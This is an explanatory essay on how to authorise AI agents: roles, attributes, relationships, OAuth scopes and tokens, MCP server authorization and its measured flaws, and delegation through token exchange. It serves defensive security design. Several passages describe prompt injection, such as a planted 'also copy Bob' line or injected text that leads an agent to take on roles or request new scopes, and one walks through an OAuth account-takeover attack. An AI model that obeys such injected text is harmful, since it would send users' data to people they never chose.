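An agent preparing a report could plan to draft it locally from approved records or to send the same records to an outside analysis service. An administrator who grants exactly the permissions the second plan needs has followed least privilege for that plan, but has still allowed a disclosure that the first plan would have avoided. The agent's role doesn't determine which plan it will choose, because the role was defined before either plan existed.

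Maria also decides from day to day how to do her job. Her employer relies on her judgement where the role leaves things open, and can hold her responsible if she misuses it. An agent that follows an instruction in a document offers neither safeguard, so excess permissions that are tolerable for Maria are riskier when an agent has them.

Sandhu and colleagues, who helped design RBAC, acknowledged part of this limit. They wrote that RBAC does not control sequences of operations, such as the steps from a purchase request to an order, and expected other controls to handle those. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's transactions also leave less to interpretation than broad permissions do. If the HR system offers the agent one operation that returns a single colleague's address, the agent can choose the colleague but can't download the directory. The objection is therefore strongest against roles made of general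 permissions like "read staff records", which are common.

### Smaller roles and temporary ones

The simplest solution is to give agents roles with fewer permissions. Microsoft recommends designing roles around tasks, such as "Summarize labeled documents" or "Create a draft ticket", rather than around teams or organisation charts. It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, and extra approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes. Maria's agent could have a role that only lets it look up one address at a time.

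Somebody has to create and maintain these roles. Sandhu and colleagues already described systems with hundreds or thousands of roles, and called managing them a formidable task. Microsoft describes how teams fall behind on this work. They give an agent a broad read-only role because it is quick, and when the agent's work grows to include fixing what it finds, they add a wider role instead of rethinking the first. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules allow a compromise that takes less work, in which a trainee holds the supervisor role with some of its transactions blocked. An agent could likewise hold an "analyst" role with some of its transactions blocked.

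Roles that each look harmless, such as access to email, files, tickets or code, can also together let an agent combine information and act in ways that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft advises companies to analyse an agent's permissions across all its systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies how to limit such combined access as one of the two main unsolved problems.

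Temporary activation shortens the time an agent holds a powerful role. Microsoft suggests that the agent keep one stable identity with a minimal role, gain more access for a particular task, and lose it automatically afterwards. This requires software to handle activation and someone to decide when to approve it. Microsoft warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice without a reliable expiry date.

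*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a system in which the agent starts with a catalogue of roles and picks the one its task needs. A router between the agent and its tools blocks calls outside the roles the agent has picked. For instance, an agent with only the "Tier 1 Support" role can't make administrator calls, even if the user insists. The experiment covered 13 tasks. On the ordinary support tasks, three models did as well with roles as with a single list of all the tools.

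In this design, the agent can take on a second role when the conversation moves to another subject. This is convenient, but injected text might also cause the agent to take on a role. The catalogue therefore has to leave out any role the agent should never have.

### Rules about attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces a fixed list of permissions with a rule about the principal, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. For example:

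```
allow if  principal.department = resource.department
     and  operation = "read"
     and  resource.label ≠ "salary"
     and  time < principal.access_ends
```

One such rule can serve every department, whereas RBAC might need a separate role for each. The rule can also include a time limit, which *LLMAC* (2026) lists among the things roles handle poorly. The row policy for London staff works the same way, by testing an attribute of each row.

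Under ABAC, administrators have to keep attributes correct instead of assigning roles. If nobody labels a new salary file, the rule above treats it as an ordinary document. Access is also harder to review, because an administrator can list who holds a role, but to find out who can read a particular file under ABAC, she has to evaluate the rules for every principal in every circumstance that might apply.

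Writing the rules in advance is also difficult when users can ask an agent for almost anything. According to *MetaPermit* (2026), fixed policies block useful work when a task needs an action that nobody foresaw, while systems that use a language model to decide can treat similar requests differently. *MetaPermit* tries to combine the two approaches by having a model infer attributes, so an administrator also has to trust those attributes.

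### Rules about relationships

Relationship-based access control decides from recorded connections between people, agents and resources. Google's Zanzibar, which handles permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube, made the approach well known, and the open-source project OpenFGA follows its design. For Maria's agent, such a system might store two facts:

```
agent:maria-agent   is viewer of   folder:reports
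folder:reports      is parent of   document:q3
```

A general rule lets anyone who can view a folder view the documents in it. When the agent requests the Q3 report, the system finds no direct connection between the agent and the report, so it follows the link from the report to its folder. The agent is a viewer of that folder, so the system allows the request. It refuses a request for a document in the payroll folder because no chain of connections leads from that document to the agent.

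OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends treating agents as separate principals and explicitly recording which users they may act for, so that an administrator can remove an agent's access without changing the user's. It argues that roles can't describe access to shared folders and workspaces without a separate role for each resource. Relationship-based permissions avoid this and let an administrator see which documents an agent can access.

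However, every application has to report each change to the system that stores the relationships. If Alice moves the Q3 report to the payroll folder and the file application fails to update the report's relationship to its folder, the agent can still read the report. A relationship also usually lasts until someone deletes it, so access for a single afternoon needs either a time condition or a reliable process that deletes the agent's relationship when the task ends.

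## What does an OAuth scope allow, and who checks it?

Once the agent has Alice's address, it still has to send the summary from Maria's mailbox. Maria could give it her password for the mail service, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with sharing a password with a program. The program has to store the password, and it gains access to far more than it needs. Maria can't shut out the program without changing the password, which shuts out every other program that uses it. Anyone who breaks into the program also gets the password.

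OAuth is a standard way to give a program an access token instead of a user's password. The token can permit less than the password does, and it expires.

### The four parties

The resource owner is whoever can grant the access, here Maria. The client is the program that requests access to act for her, here the application that runs her agent. The authorization server logs her in, requests her approval and issues tokens. The resource server, here the mail API, holds the mailbox and accepts or rejects each request.

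The authorization server and the resource server do different jobs, though one company may run both. The authorization server establishes "who is this and what were they granted", according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The resource server checks whether the token is valid there and whether its own policy allows the call.

### How the agent gets a token

In the most common arrangement, the authorization code flow, Maria approves the access in her browser:

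1. The agent's application opens the browser at the authorization server. The link contains the application's client ID, the scopes it wants (here only `mail.send`), the address to which the browser should return, and a random value called `state`. It also contains a hash (a one-way scrambled form) of a secret that the application has just generated.
2. The authorization server asks Maria to log in and shows her a consent page, which might read "Report Agent wants to send email on your behalf". She approves.
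3. The server sends the browser back to the return address with a temporary authorization code and the same `state` value. The application checks that value, so that nobody can slip it a code from a different login.
4. The application sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server, not through the browser.
5. The server checks that it issued the code to this client, that the return address is the same, and that the secret matches the hash. It then sends back an access token.

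The flow has two stages because other software may see the code in the browser, but a thief who lacks the secret can't exchange the code for a token. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), a later addition to OAuth, introduced the secret and its hash. Hardt also recommends that a code expire within ten minutes, and requires the server to refuse a code the second time someone presents it.

The agent never receives Maria's password. The model doesn't need to receive the token either, because the application can attach it to requests without including it in the text the model reads.

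### What the mail API checks

Hardt left the format of the token open. Many companies use a JSON Web Token (JWT), a piece of structured text with a digital signature. Bertocci, in *RFC 9068*, defines a common layout for these tokens. (RFCs are numbered documents that include the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF.) The main part of the agent's token, once decoded, might look like this:

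```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "mail-api",
  "client_id": "report-agent",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1796468400,
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "jti": "a41f09c7"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) and audience (`aud`) are usually web addresses, but this example uses short names. The subject (`sub`) is the user. The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, and are an hour apart. The last line is a unique number for this token.

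Bertocci requires the API to make five checks before it relies on anything in the token:

| Check | What the mail API tests | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Type | the header marks this as an access token | other signed tokens, such as proof of a login |
| Issuer | `iss` is the authorization server it trusts | tokens from other servers |
| Audience | `aud` includes the mail API | tokens for other services |
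| Signature | the signature fits the server's published key | forged or edited tokens |
| Expiry | the current time is before `exp` | old tokens |

If all five checks pass, the API looks at the token's scope list. The agent wants to send a message and the list contains `mail.send`, so this check passes too. If the agent had tried to read the inbox, the API would have refused. Adding `mail.read` to the token's text wouldn't help, because the signature would no longer match.

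The token identifies both Maria and the application, so the mail API can distinguish the agent's requests from those Maria makes in her own mail program. The file server could not make this distinction when the agent ran under her account.

Some authorization servers issue a random string instead of a JWT, and the API sends the string to the server to look up what it stands for. This takes an extra request, but the API can reject the string as soon as Maria withdraws her approval. An API that relies only on a JWT's signature keeps accepting the token until it expires, so short expiry times limit how long it works after she withdraws approval. The Linux kernel similarly lets a program keep using a file it has already opened, even if the program's permission is later removed.

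Most access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever presents them. An attacker who copies one from a log can send requests that look legitimate to the API.

### A scope sets a limit, and Maria's permissions set another

A valid token with the right scope doesn't settle which mailbox the agent may use. Suppose the agent tries to send its message from the finance director's mailbox. The token passes every check above, since `mail.send` covers sending. The mail service must then check whether Maria may send from that mailbox, and she may not:

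`allow = valid token AND scope covers the operation AND Maria may do this to this mailbox`

According to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an application acting for a user can do only what both the user and the application are allowed to do. In a Microsoft example, an application has the scope `Files.Read.All` for a user named Tom. Despite its name, the scope lets the application read only the files that Tom can already open, whether he owns them, somebody shared them with him, or a role gives him access. For mailboxes, the check on the user's own access uses the roles in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service.

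So a scope normally just limits how much of Maria's access the agent can use, without giving her any new permissions. This depends on the API making the second check, and Bertocci leaves the details of that check to each API. If a developer checked the scope but not whether Maria may open the requested mailbox, the agent would be able to read everybody's mail.

One exception is that Microsoft lets an application act under its own identity, with no user signed in. `Files.Read.All` then allows it to read every file in the organisation. Only an administrator can approve this kind of permission. The kind that requires a signed-in user has the same name, so the administrator has to notice which one the application wants. Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions of both kinds for agents that have identities in its directory.

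### "Send mail" means any mail

OAuth itself attaches no meaning to scopes. According to Hardt, they are strings that each authorization server defines, and each extra string adds to what the client may do. How finely they divide up a mailbox therefore depends on the service. Google offers these scopes, among others, for Gmail:

| Scope | What it allows | Google's category |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.send` | send email | sensitive |
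| `gmail.compose` | manage drafts and send email | restricted |
| `gmail.metadata` | view labels and headers, but not the text | restricted |
| `gmail.readonly` | view messages and settings | restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | read, compose and send email | restricted |

The `gmail.send` scope is the closest fit for Maria's task. An agent that holds only this scope can't search her inbox for passwords or delete her messages. But it can send any text to anyone, so the injected line "also copy Bob" would still work.

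Maria might prefer that the agent only write a draft, which she would check and send herself. No scope on Google's list limits the agent to drafting, because the ones that cover drafts also cover sending.

Google checks applications that request restricted scopes more strictly than those that request sensitive ones, so it treats reading mail as riskier than sending it. That ranking suits an application whose only private data would come from the mailbox. But Maria's agent has already read the company's reports from the file server, and it could use `gmail.send` to email them outside the company.

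Wei and Xiong describe how the user's restriction disappears as it passes from one system to the next. The policy "send summary S to Alice" becomes a credential that means "may send mail", and the API checks only that the token is valid. Although each step verifies something, none enforces the original policy.

Some services let users grant narrower access. In Microsoft's system, a user can give an application access to the data of a single resource, such as one team or chat, instead of every one in the organisation. This limits where an agent can act, but not what it writes there.

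### Naming the recipient

A newer standard lets a client ask for something much more specific than a scope. In their introduction to Rich Authorization Requests, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, contrast read access to a user's profile, which a scope can express, with a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, which it can't. Their solution is a parameter named `authorization_details`, which contains structured data. A mail service could define a type of request like this one:

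```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "send_mail",
    "locations": ["mail-api"],
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipients": ["alice@example.com"],
    "max_messages": 1
  }
]
```

The standard provides a few common fields, including `locations` and `actions`. The type `send_mail` and the last two fields are invented for this example, since each API has to define its own.

The agent's application sends this request in step 1 of the flow, in place of the scope or alongside it. The authorization server uses the details to show Maria a consent page, which can now read "send one message to Alice". The server then makes the approved details available to the mail API, for instance by including them in the token. When the agent tries to copy Bob, the API checks the recipients against the approved list and rejects the message.

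This would stop the example attack, but only if the mail API checks every address on every message. To enforce `max_messages`, the API must also count the messages it has sent, because the token doesn't change after the first one. The request above still doesn't restrict the message text, so the agent could send Alice a salary file instead of the summary.

Under this design, an authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown type or field, whereas it may ignore part of a requested scope. A service can also let the user complete the request. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, an application asks for access to bank accounts without naming any, and the user picks the accounts during the approval. A mail service could do the same with recipients, so if the company has two people called Alice, Maria would choose the right one herself.

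Such a request asks for every combination of the values listed in its common fields. If it lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it asks to read and write both. A client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

It is unclear how many services accept these requests, and there appears to be no survey. The standard dates from May 2023, according to the newsletter article *RFC 9396* (Moore, 2026). The OAuth toolkit Nimbus added support in July 2023, according to *Support Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)*, an entry in its issue tracker. But toolkit support is of little use until a service defines its own types and enforces them. Payments fit the model well, since a payment has an amount and a payee that a bank already checks. Gmail's published list of scopes includes nothing comparable for mail.

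*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that the standard provides no way to describe a type to a client, and no common guidance on what the client should do after a resource server refuses a request for insufficient details. A banking app's developer can read the bank's documentation and write the request into the code, but a general-purpose agent that meets a new service in the middle of a task can't rely on a developer having done this. Zehavi's proposal, which an IETF working group adopted as a draft in August 2026, would let clients discover the types at run time.

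### Consent comes before the plan

In Hardt's standard example, a user lets a printing service fetch her photos. When she approves, she knows what the service will do with them. Maria, however, approves "send email on your behalf" before her agent has opened any reports, when nobody yet knows what it will send. Wei and Xiong describe this as "authority granted before the plan existed".

The approval also applies to later requests. Microsoft explains that its login system checks whether a user has already consented, and shows the prompt only if she hasn't, so Maria's consent to Monday's summary also covers whatever the agent sends on Friday. An administrator can consent for the whole organisation, and an API's owner can approve an application in advance, so that users never see a prompt.

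A one-hour expiry time limits a thief who has copied the access token, but it hardly limits the agent, because the authorization server often issues a refresh token as well. The application can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens with the same scopes or fewer, without Maria being there.

Asking for permissions later would help, because more is known about the task by then. Microsoft's system lets applications request extra permissions while they run, and a rich request that names Alice makes sense only after Maria has given the task. But a prompt for every task means many prompts, and people who must approve everything soon stop reading them, as Betts and colleagues observed of coding agents. Choosing the smallest set of scopes for a task beforehand reduces the number of prompts, but requires a good guess about what the agent will need.

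### Tool servers as resource servers

Agents often reach an API like Gmail's through a tool server, which offers operations such as "send a message" in a form that a model can use and passes each request on to the API. The usual standard for connecting agents to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

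The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), treats a protected tool server as an OAuth resource server, with the same duties as the mail API above. When Maria's agent first connects to a mail tool server, the server returns a 401 error with the location of a description that names its authorization server. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, takes Maria through the browser flow with PKCE, and then includes the token in every request to the tool server.

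Authorization is still optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to connections over the web. A tool server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges data directly with the agent's application should instead take its credentials, such as a stored API key, from its environment.

#### One token, one audience

The client must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject any token issued for a different one. Suppose Maria's agent also uses a free translation server. If her tokens worked everywhere, the translation server's operator could use the token it receives to send mail as Maria. The mail tool server prevents this by checking the token's audience, which is the server the token was issued for, and rejecting a token that names the translation server. This check works only if the authorization server writes the right audience into the token. The specification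 requires clients to name the server even if the authorization server ignores that name.

The mail tool server must also not forward Maria's token to the mail API behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that API, issued by the API's authorization server. Forwarding could work only if the mail API accepted tokens meant for another service, which the audience check exists to prevent. The tool server can get the second token by asking Maria for another approval or, in some systems, by token exchange, in which an authorization server replaces one token with another.

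Maria's one message now depends on two tokens and two checks:

`agent → (token 1) → mail tool server → (token 2) → mail API`

The mail API never receives token 1. If Maria limited that token to writing drafts but token 2 allows sending, only the tool server's own check stops the agent from sending. A mistake in that check turns the tool server into a confused deputy, and the mail API can't detect it because token 2 is valid.

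#### Asking for more

If the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the tool server should refuse and name the scope that is missing:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="mail.send"
```

A client that acts for a user should then ask the authorization server for a token with broader scopes, which is called step-up authorization. It should retry the original request only a few times before giving up. An agent can therefore start with very little access and gain more when a task requires it, which partly addresses the problem of early consent.

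One weakness is that the token's access can only grow over a long session, unless the client's developer adds a way to drop scopes. The client asks for each new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The other weakness is that the refusal doesn't depend on why the agent made the request. If an injected instruction led the agent to try to send mail, Maria sees the same prompt as she would for her own task, and may well approve it.

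A client's first request for scopes can also be too broad. If the server's first reply doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. According to the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a careless developer might include every scope.

### What researchers found on live servers

Many servers don't follow these rules. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines that index Internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an opening message, and 7,973 replied as working servers. In a random sample of 100 of these, 99 were real MCP servers.

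Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and the remaining 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key.

The first figure somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one server in the sample exposed an internal customer database that a company had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The search engines can't reach servers inside private networks, so the study can't show how those are protected.

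The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail, and every one had at least one flaw. They confirmed 325 in total. These were the most common:

| Flaw | Servers affected (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Doesn't enforce PKCE properly | 81 |
| Doesn't show the return address on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that the client didn't register | 28 |

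The first flaw lets an attacker take over an account. The attacker registers a client with the server, giving their own website as the return address, and sends Maria a login link to the genuine authorization server, so the page looks right. If Maria approves, the server sends the authorization code to the attacker's site, and the attacker exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. Maria might have noticed the attacker's return address on the consent page, but 72 of the servers didn't show it.

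These tests don't show that every OAuth-protected MCP server is flawed. To automate them, Zhou and colleagues chose only servers that advertised automatic client registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls that blocked testing, and those servers may well be better protected. The tests examined how a client obtains a token, so they don't show how often servers accept a token with the wrong scope or one issued for another service.

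Rapid changes to MCP may explain some of the results. The first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The specification added OAuth in March 2025 and made audience checks mandatory in June. The July 2026 specification, which came out after the study, discourages automatic registration in favor of using a web address as the client's ID. The authorization server fetches the client's details from that address, including its permitted return addresses, so an attacker can't register a new return address under a trusted client's ID.

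A later study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample. Some of the servers without OAuth used fixed tokens or API keys for protection instead, but some of the fixed tokens were easy to guess or even empty.

In a wider group of 640 servers, the same study counted 687 tools that run operating-system commands and require no authentication. Anyone who can reach such a server over the network can run commands on its machine without a token. Without a token there is no scope to check, so the commands can do whatever the operating system permits the server's account to do.

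## Should an agent act with the user's permissions, its own, or only those both hold?

Every check described so far, in a kernel, a database or an API server, starts from the identity attached to the request. Whoever sets up Maria's agent chooses that identity. The agent can use Maria's own credential, an account of its own, or a credential that identifies both of them and permits only what both may do.

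Suppose Alice has since allowed Maria to edit the reports as well as read them. The sets below omit the HR system for brevity:

```
Maria = { read reports, write reports, read payroll, send mail }
Agent = { read reports, read engineering wiki, send mail }

Maria ∩ Agent = { read reports, send mail }
```

An agent that uses Maria's credential impersonates her, and its requests to the resource identify only her. In delegation, the agent acts for Maria, but its requests identify it separately from her. The table compares impersonation, a service account for the agent, and delegation limited to the permissions that Maria and the agent both hold.

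| Request | Impersonation | Service account | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report | allow | allow | allow |
| Mail the summary to Alice | allow | allow | allow |
| Overwrite a report | allow | deny | deny |
| Open a payroll file | allow | deny | deny |
| Read the engineering wiki | deny | allow | deny |
| Mail the summary to Bob too | allow | allow | allow |
| *Identity in the log* | Maria | the agent | the agent, for Maria |

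All three arrangements let the agent do its task, and limiting it to the permissions that both it and the user hold allows the fewest other actions. None of them prevents the copy from going to Bob, because neither the user's permissions nor the agent's limit the recipients.

How much the agent may do depends on more than whose identity it uses. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues point out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a system can restrict impersonation to certain operations, a short period or a single use. A delegation token, on the other hand, could carry every permission Maria has. But a system must know both identities to work out which permissions Maria and the agent share, so delegation and limiting the agent to shared permissions usually go together.

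### Using Maria's credential

Letting an agent impersonate its user takes almost no work. If Maria starts the agent from her own terminal, it has her permissions on the file server. Elsewhere, she can give it her password or let it use a browser where she is logged in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes handing personal and company credentials to agents as common.

Besides giving the agent too much access, this damages the records. Suppose a payroll file leaks and the investigators find this line in the log:

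```
user=maria  action=read  file=payroll/march.csv
```

When an agent acts under a user's account, the user can't prove that the agent read a file because of an injected instruction, and a user who read the file herself can blame the agent. NIST is concerned about this loss of non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that they can't credibly deny it, particularly for payments and health records.

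A service that mistakes an agent for its user may also handle it wrongly. In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine site with the doctor's credentials. One patient's file includes a video with a specialist's spoken comments, but the agent can process only text, so it recommends a diagnosis without using those comments. If the site had identified the reader as a text-only agent, it could have requested that a human review the video.

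Companies can register the agents their own staff use, but an online shop or a bank has little control over its customers' agents. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the business may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

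### An account of the agent's own

If Maria's agent runs under a service account without payroll access, it can't open the payroll files, even if it reads text containing instructions to do so. An administrator can disable the account without locking Maria out, and the logs separate the agent's actions from hers. Some agents also have no user to act for, such as one that checks every night whether the reports have arrived.

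The trouble comes from permissions that the agent has and Maria lacks. Suppose she asks it what the engineers plan to release next quarter. The wiki checks the agent's account and allows the request, and the agent passes the answer to Maria, who may not read the wiki. The agent has acted as a confused deputy, although Maria asked an innocent question and nobody injected anything. The wiki's log contains only this:

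```
user=report-agent  action=read  page=wiki/release-plan
```

To find out who made a request, an investigator needs the agent application's log and a way to match its entries to the wiki's. The application could check Maria's permissions before it calls the wiki, but then the wiki's protection would depend on another program's code, and the wiki couldn't detect a mistake in that code.

Sharing the agent makes this worse. If it serves a finance analyst, an engineer and a payroll clerk, its account must cover everything that any of them needs:

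`Agent ⊇ needs of user 1 ∪ needs of user 2 ∪ … ∪ needs of user n`

When users share an agent account, each new user can widen what all the others can reach through it. A separate account for each team or user limits the problem but gives administrators more accounts to manage.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't by itself limit its permissions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign counterparts advise organisations to give each agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges. According to Enterprise Security Tech, they warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while its log entries look legitimate.

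An agent that holds both credentials and can choose between them is riskier than one that holds either alone, because it has every permission in either set. Here that means five permissions, including both payroll and the wiki. If a call fails with one credential, the agent can retry it with the other.

To avoid this, a developer can decide in advance whose permissions each tool will use. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) works through this decision for an agent on Google's cloud. One query runs with a token issued on the employee's behalf, while the agent uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The application's backend sends email, but only after an approval.

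### Limiting the agent to the overlap

In 2026, the software company Red Hat built a demonstration of the overlap rule with three users, four agents and five documents. One document is open to everyone, and each of the others requires access to a particular department. The agent summarizer-tech may read engineering and finance documents, and reviewer-general may read everything. The table gives the number of accessible documents. Red Hat reports that Bob's total drops from three to two, and the other figures follow from the same rule.

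| User and departments | Directly | Through summarizer-tech | Through reviewer-general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: engineering, finance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob: finance, admin | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Carol: HR | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If an agent can use only the permissions that it and the user both hold, users can't read documents through it that they couldn't read themselves. Maria can therefore no longer use an agent to read the wiki. How much access a user loses depends on the agent's own permissions. Bob can't read the admin policies through summarizer-tech, but he keeps all his access when he uses reviewer-general. If an agent may do anything, the overlap is the user's full set of permissions, just as under impersonation. The rule protects Maria's payroll files only if someone has excluded payroll from her agent's permissions.

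The agents in the demonstration carry no tokens and contain no code for checking permissions. A separate policy engine, a program that evaluates access rules, computes the overlap between the user's permissions and the agent's, then allows or refuses each request. Developers can therefore run the same agent with different limits. The engine refuses any request that is not made on behalf of a user, so the nightly check for new reports would need a different rule.

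An API that checks both an OAuth scope and Maria's own access already limits the agent to what both allow. Landlock and OpenAI's first Windows prototype for Codex also enforce an overlap, but they leave the agent running under the user's account, so narrowing its permissions doesn't make it clearer in the log whether the user or the agent acted.

Limiting an agent to permissions that both it and the user hold can also be too strict. A company might want its agent to tell any manager the average salary in a department without revealing individual salaries. The agent would have to read records that the manager may not see, so this rule would block it. A service account could give the agent access, but the company would then rely on the agent to reveal only the average. It is safer for the HR system to offer an operation that returns only averages, and to let both managers and the agent use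 it.

### Principals that include the program

Security researchers were looking for a richer kind of principal long before language models existed. In *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity* (2005), Abadi, Birrell and Wobber objected that operating systems treat every program in a user's session as though the user fully trusted it. Laurie made the same objection four years later.

They proposed a compound principal, whose name records how the user logged in and which programs led to the request. If Maria logs in and starts her agent, and the agent starts the program `cat` to read a file, the file system would see:

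```
/bin/login @ /users/maria + /bin/agent + /bin/cat
```

The `@` shows that the login program has taken on the role of Maria, and each `+` shows that one program has started another. The operating system adds these parts, so a program can't leave itself out. The system identifies each program by a cryptographic fingerprint of its files.

An ACL then becomes a pattern that the whole name must match. The payroll folder's ACL might contain:

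```
/bin/login @ /users/maria + /bin/payroll
```

Maria can open the folder when she starts the payroll program herself. Her agent can't open it, even by starting the payroll program, because the name would then include `+ /bin/agent` in the middle. A different pattern could give one program access no matter who runs it. Abadi and colleagues suggest this for support files that Microsoft Office needs but users have no reason to open, which a strict overlap of permissions can't handle.

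An administrator can also mark a program as a service, so that it starts under a new name of its own, with no record of who launched it. An agent started that way would again be like a service account.

Abadi and colleagues designed their system for a single computer and set aside compatibility with existing systems. Someone writing an ACL would also learn little about an agent from the system's fingerprints, since an agent's program files don't determine what it will request.

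### Token exchange

OAuth has a way to put both identities in one credential. In token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, a program trades the tokens it has for a new one:

1. The agent's application sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents Maria, for whom the agent is acting, and the actor token represents the agent. The application also names the service it wants to use and the scopes it needs.
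2. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can include an entry called `may_act` that names the agent, or the server can rely on its own policy.
3. The server issues a new token, which the application presents to the mail API.

The main part of the new token might read:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "mail-api",
  "scope": "mail.send",
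  "exp": 1796468460,
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
}
```

The `act` ("actor") entry records the delegation, so the mail API can apply one rule to Maria and another to her agent, and log both names. A payment system could use both names to stop Maria from initiating a payment and having her agent authorise it.

If the application sends only Maria's token, the new token will identify only her, so the result can't be delegation. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee an `act` entry, because the server's policy determines what it issues.

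The standard does not require limiting an agent to the permissions that both it and the user hold. In Jones and colleagues' delegation example, the new token has the same scopes as the user's original token, and the actor's token lists no scopes. They suggest using scopes and short token lifetimes to limit abuse, but an authorization server restricts the agent to shared permissions only if someone configures it to.

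#### Earlier actors don't count

One program often calls another. Suppose Maria's agent uses a file tool server, which exchanges the token it receives for a new one that a document API accepts. The new token then contains one `act` entry inside another:

```
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "file-tool-server",
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
}
```

The outermost entry identifies the current actor, and the inner one records the earlier actor. According to the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and the API must not consider them when it decides on access. It has to base that decision on Maria, the tool server and the token's other top-level contents, such as its scope.

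Giving the tool server a new token can undo the limit on the agent. Suppose Maria and the tool server may both read and write reports, but the agent may only read them. The API would refuse a write from the agent, but it accepts the same write from the tool server unless the authorization server left write permission out of the new token. Whether each token in such a chain permits no more than the one before it depends on how systems narrow credentials.

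Red Hat's policy engine computes the overlap between the permissions of every actor in a delegation chain, so an agent's limits still apply after it calls another program. Red Hat presents its tokens as following RFC 8693, but it reverses the standard's order by making the agent the subject and putting the user inside `act`. An API that followed the standard would read such a token as the user acting on behalf of the agent, so two companies that both support token exchange could still misread each other's delegations.

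#### Stolen and cancelled tokens

An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Maria's original token is cancelled, the new one may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. The new token lasts a minute in one of the standard's examples and an hour in another.

The standard also lets each company decide whether a program must prove its identity before exchanging a token. Jones and colleagues warn that without such proof, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.

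### Work on a standard for agent identity

Token exchange doesn't show the mail API that the actor is an AI agent, because the `act` entry could also identify a human assistant or an ordinary program. South and colleagues argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for the action.

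They propose building this on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that many websites use for login. Maria would log in with her identity provider, register her agent there and issue it a delegation token, which a service could check with the same provider. The token could also describe the agent's abilities and known weaknesses, which would have helped in the telemedicine case. She could give her assistant one credential for work and another for private errands, so that her employer's systems would reject the private one.

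Identifying an agent can reduce its user's privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone whose agent books a flight that suits a medical condition and a secret job interview. If several services receive the same identifier for the agent, they can combine what they know about the person. Flanagan notes that a service can often establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. Token exchange allows this because the subject can be a pseudonym. Maria's company keeps its log to show who did what, so if the log used pseudonyms, someone would have to be able to look up the real names.

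The standards bodies agree on much of the principle but not on a format. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, observes that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to record what type of entity the actor is. Such proposals have no official standing unless a working group adopts them.

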